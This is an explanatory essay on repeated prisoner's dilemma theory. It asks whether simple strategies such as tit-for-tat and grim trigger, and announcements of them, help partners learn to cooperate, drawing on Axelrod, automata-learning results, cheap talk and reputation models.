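# Are simple strategies that announce their behaviour easier to learn to cooperate with?

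## The claim and the games used to test it

When two agents interact repeatedly, each one's best behaviour depends on how the other will respond, which neither knows at the start. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty. Two firms setting prices or two governments setting tariffs can lose some of the gains from cooperation while they spend many early encounters learning what the other does. According to an old argument, an agent can shorten this period by following a simple rule and making it plain. The other agent then quickly learns how the rule responds to cooperation and defection, and starts to cooperate sooner if the rule rewards cooperation.

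The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He worked it out for one game, the prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly by the same two players.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. With Axelrod's payoffs the four possible results are these (the first player's points come first):

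| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting scores more in both cases, and the same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is two industrial nations with trade barriers. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

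Any four payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma if defecting alone is best for a player, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone. Axelrod adds the condition that mutual cooperation must beat the average of the best and worst payoffs (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Repetition lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In theory, this does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for defecting in the last round, so both defect there. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens,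 defecting in the second-to-last round can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument does not apply to an open-ended game.

The usual way to model an open-ended game is with a continuation probability *w*, the chance after each round that another follows. The same number can stand for how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. One point in every round is then worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9 that is 10 points, so mutual cooperation throughout, at 3 points a round, is worth 30.

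### Four strategies and a test

A strategy is a full plan: it fixes what a player does after every possible history of the game. Four very short ones come up constantly. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the other player altogether. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and defects for ever after. (Grim trigger is nearly as old as the game. The mathematician John Nash described it in comments on a draft of Flood's report.)

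Each strategy's payoff depends on how its partner responds. The calculations below assume *w* = 0.9 and a partner who knows the strategy and plays the best reply to it.

| Strategy | Best reply | Strategy earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 50 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |

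All four strategies are about as simple as a strategy can be, but only two give a well-informed partner a reason to cooperate, and those two do so only if future moves count for enough. Tit-for-tat remembers a single move, so the best way to exploit it is to defect either every time or every other time. Axelrod calculates that at *w* = 0.9, defecting every time earns 14 points and alternating earns 26.3, while steady cooperation earns 30. With these payoffs, cooperation stays the best reply as long as *w* is at least 2/3. At *w* = 0.3, however, defecting every time earns 5.4 and cooperating earns 4.3. A partner who understood tit-for-tat perfectly would then defect against it, and understanding it sooner would only make the partner defect sooner.

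A partner usually has to work out the strategy from the moves, and here a difficulty appears. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves against a partner who cooperates. Nothing tells them apart until somebody defects. One entrant to Axelrod's second computer tournament, David Gladstein, wrote a program called TESTER that defects in the first round to see what happens. If the other player ever answers with a defection, TESTER "apologizes" by cooperating and plays tit-for-tat from then on. Six rounds against tit-for-tat go like this:

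| Round | Tit-for-tat | TESTER | Points (tit-for-tat, TESTER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

The test interrupts cooperation for only two rounds, and both players finish with 17 points, one fewer than if they had cooperated from the start. The retaliation in round 2 rules out always cooperate, and the return to cooperation in round 3 rules out grim trigger.

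The same test fails badly against grim trigger, which defects from round 2 onward despite TESTER's apology. After six rounds TESTER has 8 points and grim trigger has 13, and both defect in every later round. Against always cooperate, TESTER meets no retaliation and exploits its opponent, cooperating for two more rounds and then defecting every other round.

The benefit of an announcement therefore varies a lot with the strategy. If a tit-for-tat player could announce the rule beforehand and be believed, each side would gain about a point. A believed announcement of grim trigger would prevent a permanent loss of cooperation. Announcing always cooperate would only let an exploiter defect without testing first.

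### Axelrod's argument for clarity

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, and he attributed part of its success to what he called clarity. It answers each defection with exactly one defection and each cooperation with cooperation. The other player can easily spot this pattern and predict that cooperating now will bring cooperation in the next round. If the game is likely enough to continue, the other player can do no better than to cooperate. For this to work, Axelrod says, the other player must have the possibility of tit-for-tat in mind, recognize it when they meet it, and then see that it cannot be exploited.

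Axelrod contrasts this with chess, a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A chess player benefits from hiding a plan, because the opponent may make mistakes through not understanding it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs the opponent's cooperation, and a confused opponent is less likely to give it. Axelrod's worst case is a rule so intricate that its choices look random. A player who seems to act at random also seems unresponsive, and the sensible choice against an unresponsive player is to defect. Explaining the rule may not help much. Axelrod remarks that people who hear complicated reasons for a decision may suspect that they were made up for the occasion.

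The same argument favours responding to defection promptly, so that the other player learns it doesn't work. In a short adaptation of his book, Axelrod writes that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, and that the tournaments changed his mind. If a player lets several defections pass before reacting, the other side may conclude that defection works, and that lesson is hard to undo.

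This is a plausible account of why tit-for-tat does well, but people sometimes read too much into it. Tit-for-tat is clear, but it is also never the first to defect, quick to retaliate and quick to forgive, and Axelrod credits its record to the combination. A tournament victory alone cannot show how much the clarity contributed. Clarity also helps a strategy only when the best reply to it is to cooperate. Axelrod accepts this when he discusses the value of having others know one's strategy. His example is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner who knows the rule can defect every other round without ever triggering retaliation.

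### Simplicity, legibility and announcement

"A simple strategy that announces its behaviour" runs together properties that can come apart.

A strategy is simple if a player can carry it out with few internal states, that is, with little memory of past play. Always-defect needs one state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

A strategy is legible if the opponent can correctly infer its rule from its moves, messages or text. Simple strategies are often legible, but not always. A player who tosses a coin every round follows one of the simplest possible rules, yet an observer needs many rounds to become confident that the moves don't follow a more complex one. Grim trigger is also simple, since it cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, but an opponent who sees only its moves can't learn about the punishment before triggering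 it. Conversely, a long contract can be complicated and still leave a careful reader in little doubt about what will happen.

An announcement is a statement, made before or during play, of what a player will do. Axelrod's clarity argument does not involve announcements. He assumes that players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments and know nothing about each other except the history of their own game. Under those conditions, he writes, "words not backed by actions are so cheap as to be meaningless". His evidence is therefore about how easily players can recognise a strategy from its behaviour. His model does not cover the idea that a player should also declare its rule, although he allows that words can help.

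In Axelrod's favourite historical case, soldiers learned to cooperate mostly from each other's conduct, but partly from an announcement. On the Western Front in the First World War, small units that faced each other for months often held their fire as long as the other side did. Each side could shell the other's ration wagons, and each could see that the other refrained. Axelrod also quotes a report that a flag marked places that snipers on both sides treated as out of bounds. The flag was an announcement enforced only by the prospect of retaliation.

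Announcements differ in how much stands behind them. Take a player who declares before the first round, "I will play tit-for-tat."

- If the words cost nothing and bind nobody, the declaration is cheap talk. A player who means to defect can say the same thing.
- If the other side can check the declaration, for instance by reading the program that will make the moves, it is a verified disclosure. The reader now knows what the program does, but its owner may still be free to replace it later.
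- If the player cannot depart from the declared strategy at all, the declaration is a binding commitment, and the other side can treat the rule as a fixed fact.

The difference matters most when the announced action would hurt the player who carries it out. Axelrod gives the example of the American threat to start a major war if the Soviet Union seized West Berlin. If the Soviet Union had done so, the United States might well have preferred not to fight. Words alone could not make the threat credible, so the United States tried to back it with a reputation for keeping such guarantees.

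### Speed, level and share

"Easier to cooperate with" also needs a careful definition. It may mean that cooperation starts after fewer rounds, or that the players cooperate more often once their behaviour has settled. The phrase tends to obscure how the players divide the gains, since a partner can be very easy to understand and still take most of the profit.

Axelrod illustrates this with a "bully" that alternates between defecting and cooperating, but never cooperates again if the other player defects even once. The rule needs only three states. If the other player knows the rule and believes it, and *w* is 0.9, defecting from the start earns them 10 points. Cooperating in every round earns them 14.2, even though they are exploited in half of the rounds, and no other reply does better. So the other player cooperates from the first round, and the bully earns 40.5 points, compared with the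 30 that tit-for-tat would have earned.

The bully's announcement is a complete success if the measure is how soon the partner begins to cooperate. But there is less cooperation than with tit-for-tat, because the bully defects half the time. The two players together make 54.7 points instead of a possible 60, and the split is lopsided. Axelrod concludes that a reputation as a bully is the best one to have, better than a reputation for tit-for-tat, but adds that it is fortunately hard to acquire. A would-be bully has to defect often before anyone believes in the rule, which invites retaliation, and the other player may also be trying to build a reputation for toughness.

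Most studies measure only some of these outcomes. Many report an average score per round, which can be the same for quite different histories. Two players who are slow to learn, defecting for the first 20 rounds of 100 and cooperating for the remaining 80, average 2.6 points each. So do two players who cooperate from the first round but lapse into mutual defection every fifth round.

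## Theory: how long it takes to learn a strategy

Axelrod's argument for clarity depends on the partner learning the rule quickly. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how long this can take, mostly for games in which only one player learns. One player, the leader, picks a strategy and keeps to it. The other, the follower, watches the leader's moves and looks for the best reply.

Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, note that a player in a repeated game may be doing three things at once: playing for points, working out the opponent's strategy, and "training" the opponent by acting to shape what the opponent expects. If both players do all three, each is trying to learn a strategy that keeps changing. Mor and colleagues simplify the problem by holding one player's strategy fixed, as most of this research does.

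### A fixed opponent as a decision problem

Against a fixed strategy, each of the follower's moves earns points now and puts the leader into an internal state that determines what the leader does next. The follower therefore faces a Markov decision process. Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, note that a standard learning algorithm can solve such a problem, so the algorithm can find the best reply to a fixed opponent if it tracks enough of the past.

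For tit-for-tat the whole problem fits in four lines:

| Tit-for-tat is about to | Follower plays | Follower's points | Tit-for-tat will then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | Cooperate |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | Defect |

There are two states and two moves, which makes four combinations. A follower who plays defect, defect, cooperate, cooperate tries all four in four rounds and scores 9 points, whereas steady cooperation would have scored 12.

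The follower has to keep track of the strategy's state, which for tit-for-tat is just the follower's own last move. To a follower who forgets that move, tit-for-tat seems to cooperate and defect for no reason, and defecting looks better in every round. In Littman and Stone's runs, a learner without this memory usually ended far below the payoff of mutual cooperation.

Strategies with longer memories can take much longer to learn. Each round has four possible results, so a strategy that remembers the last *k* rounds can distinguish up to 4^*k* histories, which is 4 for one round, 64 for three and 1,024 for five. The follower sees the leader's response to only one history per round, so if all 1,024 matter, it needs at least 1,024 rounds to see every response.

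The time also depends on which strategies the follower thinks possible. If the follower is sure that the leader responds only to the follower's last move, there are four candidates: tit-for-tat, its reverse, always cooperate and always defect. The follower can identify the leader's strategy after seeing one response to cooperation and one to defection. If the leader might respond to both players' moves in the last round, there are 16 candidates, and with the last two rounds there are 65,536. If there is no limit on the strategies the leader might use, the follower can never be certain, because a leader who plays tit-for-tat for 1,000 rounds and then defects forever makes the same moves as tit-for-tat for those 1,000 rounds. So a simple strategy is quick to learn only if the follower assumes that it is simple. Axelrod's requirement that the partner have tit-for-tat in mind is much the same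 condition.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

Learning the rule is half the job, since the follower must then work out what to do about it. A best reply in a decision problem of this kind needs only one fixed choice for each state. With two states and two moves there are four such plans. Two of them begin by cooperating, so they never reach the state in which tit-for-tat defects, and they produce the same moves. That leaves three patterns of play to compare, with *w* as the continuation probability:

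- Steady cooperation earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).
- Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
- Alternation, starting with a defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²).

Multiplying the first two by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperation beats constant defection when 3 > 5 − 4*w*, or *w* > 1/2. Multiplying the first and third by (1 − *w*²) shows that cooperation beats alternation when 3(1 + *w*) > 5, or *w* > 2/3. A quicker way to get the second threshold is to note that someone who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, which leaves them worse off when 3*w* > 2.

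Between the two thresholds, more knowledge leads to less cooperation. At *w* = 0.6, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points and constant defection 6.5, so a follower who has compared only those two will cooperate. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.8, so a follower who learns enough about tit-for-tat to discover this will start defecting every other round.

### A hidden sequence

A strategy with few states can still take a long time to learn. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) gives the standard example, a strategy that defects until the follower happens to play one particular sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. Other researchers have compared it to a combination lock. The strategy needs only *k* + 1 states for a sequence of *k* moves, but the follower can't tell which of the 2^*k*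 possible sequences is the right one.

Each new move completes at most one sequence that the follower has not yet tried. For a ten-move sequence, which takes 11 states, an unlucky follower needs at least 1,033 rounds to try all 1,024 possibilities. For a twenty-move sequence, an unlucky follower needs more than a million rounds.

In Fortnow and Whang's version, once the follower finds the sequence, the leader cooperates for as long as the follower defects, so the follower learns to exploit the leader. The search would take just as long if the leader rewarded the sequence with mutual cooperation, because the count includes only the rounds before the follower finds it.

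The search takes so long because the follower gets no partial credit. The leader defects after nine correct moves just as it does after none. Suppose instead that the leader cooperated for a round after each correct move and went back to the beginning after a wrong one. The strategy would still have 11 states, but the follower could find the sequence one move at a time, in at most 65 rounds. (An announcement of the ten moves would do away with the search altogether, if the follower believed it.)

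In a game of ordinary length, even a short sequence can prevent cooperation. Trying all 16 sequences of four moves takes at least 19 rounds, and at *w* = 0.9 a game has about a 14% chance of lasting longer than that. The follower could instead have collected a point in every round by defecting.

### Grim trigger and the cost of finding out

TESTER's game against grim trigger showed that a follower can't learn this rule by trial and then make use of the lesson.

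A learning algorithm sometimes has to try moves that look worse, in case they turn out to be better. Littman and Stone's learners choose at random in a tenth of all rounds. Since there are only two moves, half of these random choices are defections for a learner that has settled on cooperation, so it still defects in 5% of rounds. Its chance of never defecting in 50 rounds is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average the first random defection comes in round 20, and grim trigger defects in every round after it.

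A follower loses much less by testing tit-for-tat with one defection than by testing grim trigger. At *w* = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points against either strategy. A follower who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gets 29.3 points, while one who defects in the first round against grim trigger can get at most 14.

Testing which strategy the leader is playing can earn the follower slightly less than cooperating in every round. Suppose the follower thinks the leader is equally likely to be playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. To test, the follower defects in the first round, cooperates until the leader's responses show which strategy it is playing, and then plays the best reply. This earns 48.2 points against always cooperate, 29.3 against tit-for-tat and 12.3 against grim trigger, for an average of 29.9. Cooperating in every round earns 30. If a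 few more of the candidate strategies were grim triggers, testing would be clearly worse.

Learning may not have to come before cooperation, because a follower who cooperates with any of these three leaders from the start loses no time, even though it learns nothing.

### What theorists have proved about finite automata

The general results concern finite automata. Here, an automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after each possible move by the opponent. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the hidden-sequence strategy are all examples.

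Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a game between a player who must use a finite automaton and one who has no such limit. They assumed the automaton is connected, meaning that some series of the opponent's moves leads from any state to any other. They proved that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton.

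Gilboa and Samet also show that the weaker player can sometimes use this for "blackmail", even though it seems to favour the stronger one. An example is a seven-state version of Axelrod's bully whose punishment is long but not endless. It alternates between defecting and cooperating, and answers any defection with five rounds of defection before starting again.

A follower who cooperates throughout averages 1.5 points a round. One who defects whenever the bully cooperates gets 0 points, then 5, then 1 in each of the next five rounds, an average of about 1.43. One who always defects averages 1. A follower who reliably finds the best reply therefore cooperates throughout, which gives the bully an average of 4 points a round and makes good learners worth bullying.

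Gilboa and Samet's theorem compares payoffs in the long run, so it doesn't count the points lost while learning, however many rounds the learning takes. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) notes that Gilboa and Samet's method may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. The theorem also doesn't cover grim trigger, whose automaton is not connected because no move leads back from permanent defection.

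Fortnow and Whang allowed such "vengeful" strategies again by giving the follower a grace period, which means comparing its long-run payoff only with what it could still have earned after the same opening moves. They prove that, under this weaker standard, a single computable strategy eventually does as well as possible against every finite automaton.

But the weaker standard matters a great deal for cooperation, because it counts a follower as playing optimally even if they set off grim trigger in the third round and earn 1 point a round ever after. Their method even causes grim trigger to defect permanently. It first drives the automaton into a group of states that it cannot leave, whatever the follower plays, and for grim trigger the only such group is permanent defection. It then applies Gilboa and Samet's procedure.

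Fortnow and Whang use the hidden-sequence strategy to prove that no method can learn quickly against all automata. For any follower and any number of states *n*, there is an automaton with *n* states against which the follower earns at most 1 point a round for the first 2^(*n* − 1) rounds.

By contrast, they found that in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player tries to show the same side of a coin as the other, a follower can learn to win every round against any finite automaton. The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially (as some fixed power) with the automaton's number of states. In matching pennies, a player who predicts the opponent's move can always win the round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader can withhold reward by defecting, which leaves the follower with at most 1 point, however good the prediction. Leaders can sustain cooperation because they can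 reward and punish, but this also means that a follower may have to search for the behaviour they reward.

Freund and colleagues describe this as the difference between predicting an opponent and steering it. In their example, a game called contract, the follower gets a point only when both sides sign. One of their leaders signs only if the follower passed up a chance to sign at certain fixed numbers of rounds back. If the follower signs at every opportunity, the leader soon refuses for good, so the follower has to keep passing up some chances. Freund and colleagues give a fast algorithm that earns at least half of the best possible payoff against any leader of this type. An automaton for such a rule may need exponentially many states, because it has to remember so much of the recent past. The number of states can therefore be a poor guide to how long learning takes. A follower can quickly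 learn to do fairly well against a rule with a huge number of states, while a hidden sequence with 11 may take a thousand rounds.

A better guide is how easily a follower can reach every state. Freund and colleagues measure this by cover time, the number of random moves needed for a better-than-even chance of visiting every state from any starting point. They prove that a follower can efficiently learn to play almost optimally in any game if the cover time grows only polynomially with the number of states. This holds even if the automaton picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities in each state. Tit-for-tat has a cover time of two rounds. For a hidden sequence, the cover time grows exponentially with its length. For grim trigger it is infinite, because once it starts defecting, random moves never lead back to cooperation.

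### Equilibrium strategies and a stricter idea of simplicity

Mor and colleagues found that the problem remains even when the leader chooses a strategy that gives the follower a reason to cooperate. Such a strategy is arguably a more sensible choice for a leader than a hidden sequence.

Their automata have two parts. A "consensus cycle" is a series of moves that gives each side an agreed average payoff, and a punishment chain awaits a follower who departs from it. The follower does best to stay in the cycle, but does not know at the start which moves the cycle requires. At each new state a guess has an even chance of being wrong. With ten states in the cycle, the chance of getting through the first lap by luck is 1 in 1,024. If the way out of the punishment chain is a hidden sequence, the expected learning time is again exponential. (Mor and colleagues put it at the order of 2^*Q* for *Q*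 states. With half of the states in the chain, as in their construction, the search is closer to 2^(*Q*/2), which is still exponential.)

They conclude that the number of states doesn't capture what people mean by simple, because an automaton with a hidden sequence is more complicated than one of the same size whose states are all alike. Their stricter definition counts an automaton as simple if no other automaton achieves the same agreed payoffs with fewer states, or with the same number of states in fewer blocks of identical ones. Such an automaton has one consensus cycle and at most one punishment chain. The follower can always leave the chain with an ordinary apology, which means cooperating for a certain number of rounds.

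Mor and colleagues prove that a follower can learn any automaton of this kind in polynomial time, provided the follower knows beforehand that the leader's automaton belongs to this class. The theorem is printed with a linear bound, but the proof supports only a polynomial one. It shows that there are fewer than 24*Q*³ such automata with *Q* states, few enough for a follower to go through them. Of these results, this comes closest to the claim that simple strategies are easier to learn to cooperate with, but it depends on a definition of simplicity that excludes the hard cases.

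Some limit on complexity is still necessary. Fortnow and Whang construct a leader whose moves take only polynomial time to compute, but no follower that runs on a computer can learn to play well against it. Each averages at most 2.5 points a round in the long run, although a reply that averages 4 exists.

Even a follower who knows the leader's rule may be unable to work out the best reply. The calculation is easy for an automaton whose moves lead to definite next states. But if chance decides the next state, Freund and colleagues show that even approximating the best possible payoff is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method is known. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, prove a similar result for games of fixed length. Finding the best reply to a leader's strategy is computationally hard in general, even if the strategy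 itself runs fast. However, a follower can efficiently compute the best reply to the simple automata they design for leaders. Simplicity can therefore help even a follower who already knows the rule, because announcing the rule doesn't remove the need to compute a reply.

### When simplicity helps

A strategy with few states is easier for a follower to learn to cooperate with, provided that feedback comes quickly, mistakes are reversible, and cooperation is the best reply.

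Delayed feedback weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a version of tit-for-tat copies the follower's move from *d* rounds earlier. A defection still gains 2 points at once, but the 3-point loss comes *d* rounds later, with a weight of *w*^*d*. Cooperation is the best reply only if *w*^*d* is at least 2/3, so at *w* = 0.9 the delay can be at most three rounds. The delay also makes the rule harder to learn, because the leader must remember *d* moves, which takes 2^*d* states, and a follower who connects each response with its own last move will misidentify which move caused it.

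The last column of this table shows how much the follower's total changes, at *w* = 0.9, if the follower defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards. Against grim trigger, the follower keeps defecting, because cooperating would lose more.

| Leader's strategy | States | Response to a defection | Way back to cooperation | Follower's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | Next round | Cooperate once | −0.7 |
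| Tit-for-tat, four rounds late | 16 | Four rounds later | Keep cooperating | +0.03 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | Next round | None | −16 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | None | Not needed | +2 |

Tit-for-tat meets all four conditions. The follower loses less than a point by testing it and sees clearly that defecting doesn't pay. Grim trigger fails only the condition that mistakes be reversible.

"Always cooperate" also has few states, quick feedback and reversible mistakes, but the best reply to it is to defect, and the follower can learn that from a single test.

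## Theory: what an announcement adds, and when to believe it

A follower who already knows the leader's rule doesn't need to test it. In the earlier example, the leader was equally likely to be playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, at *w* = 0.9, and the follower averaged 29.9 points by testing and 30 by cooperating in every round. If the leader truthfully announces its strategy and the follower believes it, the follower earns 50 points against always cooperate and 30 against each of the others, for an average of 36.7.

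All of the improvement over steady cooperation comes from exploiting players who always cooperate. A tit-for-tat player gains most from announcing its rule when the follower would otherwise defect throughout for fear of meeting a defector.

### Two thresholds for cooperation

The fear of meeting a defector raises the continuation probability at which cooperation makes sense. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, work with a prisoner's dilemma that pays 120 points for defecting alone, 75 each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection and 15 for cooperating alone. (They designed it for an experiment in which people face a computer that they know plays grim trigger.)

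Against a known grim trigger, a player earns 75/(1 − *w*) by always cooperating and 120 + 30*w*/(1 − *w*) by always defecting. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperating earns more when 75 > 120 − 90*w*. The threshold for *w* is therefore (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5.

Now suppose the player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be playing grim trigger or always defect, and must choose between the same two strategies. The totals are:

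| Player's strategy | Opponent plays grim trigger | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 75/(1 − *w*) | 15 + 30*w*/(1 − *w*) |
| Always defect | 120 + 30*w*/(1 − *w*) | 30/(1 − *w*) |

Adding up each row and multiplying by (1 − *w*) gives 90 + 15*w* for grim trigger and 150 − 90*w* for always defect. Grim trigger has the higher total only if *w* is above (120 + 30 − 75 − 15)/(120 − 15), or 0.571. Game theorists then call grim trigger risk dominant, meaning it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy.

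When *w* is between 0.5 and 0.571, a player who would otherwise defect will cooperate if they believe an announcement of grim trigger. At *w* = 0.55, cooperating gains 10 points against grim trigger and loses 15 against a defector. If the two opponents are equally likely, the player should defect, but if an announcement raises the chance of grim trigger above 60%, they should cooperate.

The same calculation gives the confidence a player needs at other continuation probabilities. The loss from cooperating with a defector is always 15 points, because the player makes that mistake only once.

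| *w* | Gain from cooperating with grim trigger | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 3.75 | 80% |
| 0.55 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 360 | 4% |

So in a long game, even a rather doubtful announcement can be enough. Below 0.5, even complete belief in the announcement doesn't help, because defecting is the best reply to grim trigger.

Announcing tit-for-tat works over a narrower range of *w* than announcing grim trigger. With these payoffs, a single defection against tit-for-tat gains 45 points now and loses 60 in the next round, so steady cooperation is the best reply only if *w* is above 0.75. At *w* = 0.6, a partner who believes they face tit-for-tat earns 187.5 points by cooperating and 201.6 by defecting every other round. If they believe they face grim trigger, they earn 187.5 by cooperating and only 165 by defecting. Grim trigger is therefore a rather good strategy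 to announce, at least while nobody defects by accident, even though it is terrible for a partner to discover by trial.

### When words are credible

All this assumes that the follower believes the announcement. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, ask when a listener has reason to believe a statement that costs nothing and binds nobody. In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't care which of three equally good restaurants they choose. Susan says that she is going to the second. Roberto can check her statement with three questions:

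- If Susan is going there, does she want him to believe it?
- If she is going somewhere else, would she still want him to believe it?
- If she thinks he believes it, does she have a reason to go there?

The answers are yes, no and yes. The first two make the statement self-signalling, which means that Susan wants to make it if and only if it is true. The third makes it self-committing, since Roberto's belief gives her a reason to keep her word. Farrell and Rabin consider a statement with both properties highly credible. (It is also consistent with rational play for Roberto to treat everything Susan says as noise, but people who share a language don't normally do that.)

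A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma has neither property. Susan wants Roberto to cooperate whatever she plans to do, and she does better by defecting whether or not he believes her. Roberto also does better by defecting, even if he believes her.

The harder case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. Her announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to hunt stag too.

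Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that the statement is still worthless as evidence. When Artemis hunts rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope doesn't. So even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to expect a stag hunt, and she will say the same thing as if she planned to hunt stag. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will, and on Aumann's argument the announcement shouldn't make her any surer.

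Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate on stag. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes an earlier reply by Farrell, who finds Aumann's criticism compelling if Artemis chooses her move before her message, but less clearly so if she speaks before choosing. If she speaks first and expects Calliope to believe her, she has every reason to choose stag, and Calliope can work this out. I doubt logic alone can settle the disagreement, because both views are consistent with rational play.

 

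### "I will play tit-for-tat"

The same two tests apply to a player who announces tit-for-tat before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Axelrod's payoffs and *w* = 0.9, if the listener believes the announcement and answers with tit-for-tat, the speaker does best by playing tit-for-tat as announced. The announcement is therefore self-committing.

But this depends on how the listener replies. Unconditional cooperation is also a best reply to tit-for-tat, but a speaker who expects the listener to cooperate unconditionally would get 50 points instead of 30 by breaking its word. So a listener who trusts the announcement must still be ready to retaliate, or the speaker loses its reason to be honest.

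The announcement is not self-signalling. A speaker who plans to defect in every round earns 14 points if the listener opens with cooperation and 10 if the listener defects from the start. The speaker therefore gains 4 points if a false announcement persuades the listener to open with cooperation, so the listener can't tell honest players from defectors by the announcement alone.

Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output and return to full production if either cheats. The proposer would like its rival to cut output even if it doesn't intend to do so itself. Farrell and Rabin add that the proposal would be self-signalling if cheating led to something sufficiently worse than never having cooperated, as a price war might be. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating can't lead to anything worse than never having cooperated, because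 a player who keeps defecting gets at least 1 point in every round, whatever the other does.

A listener who doubts the announcement can test it by defecting in the first round and cooperating from then on if the speaker opened with cooperation as promised. Compared with trusting the speaker at once, a listener who tests scores 0.7 points less if the speaker plays tit-for-tat and 1 point more if the speaker always defects. The listener should trust the announcement immediately only if it is at least 59% likely to be true. Below that, testing is better, and cooperation starts two rounds later. For an announcement of grim trigger, the threshold is only 6%, because testing a true announcement would lose the listener 16 points.

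An announcement of tit-for-tat also contains a threat that the speaker may not want to carry out. Suppose the listener also plays tit-for-tat and defects once by mistake. If the speaker retaliates, the two take turns defecting and the speaker earns 26.3 points from then on. If it lets the defection pass, it earns 30. The speaker does better by retaliating if the listener will apologise anyway, since it then earns 5 points once and 3 in every later round, or 32 in all. Grim trigger's threat is more credible. Once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone, although both would gain if they could agree to start again.

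### Reputation in place of words

A leader whose words prove little can let its record speak for it. The classic result is by Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The strategy to which the long-lived player would most like to commit is called its Stackelberg strategy. If opponents give any positive probability, however small, to the possibility that the player always follows this strategy, then a sufficiently patient player earns almost as much as a binding commitment would bring, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

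MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) gives the idea behind the theorem: if the player always takes the same action, opponents eventually expect it and respond accordingly. This can happen quickly. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that a baker is committed to good bread, and each orders only if good bread seems at least 50% likely. All customers see the day's bread, even those who don't order. Whenever a customer stays away and the bread is good, the probability that the baker is committed more than doubles. Seven doublings would take it past 100%, so if the bread is always good, at most six customers can stay away. If the initial probability is one in ten thousand, the limit is 13.

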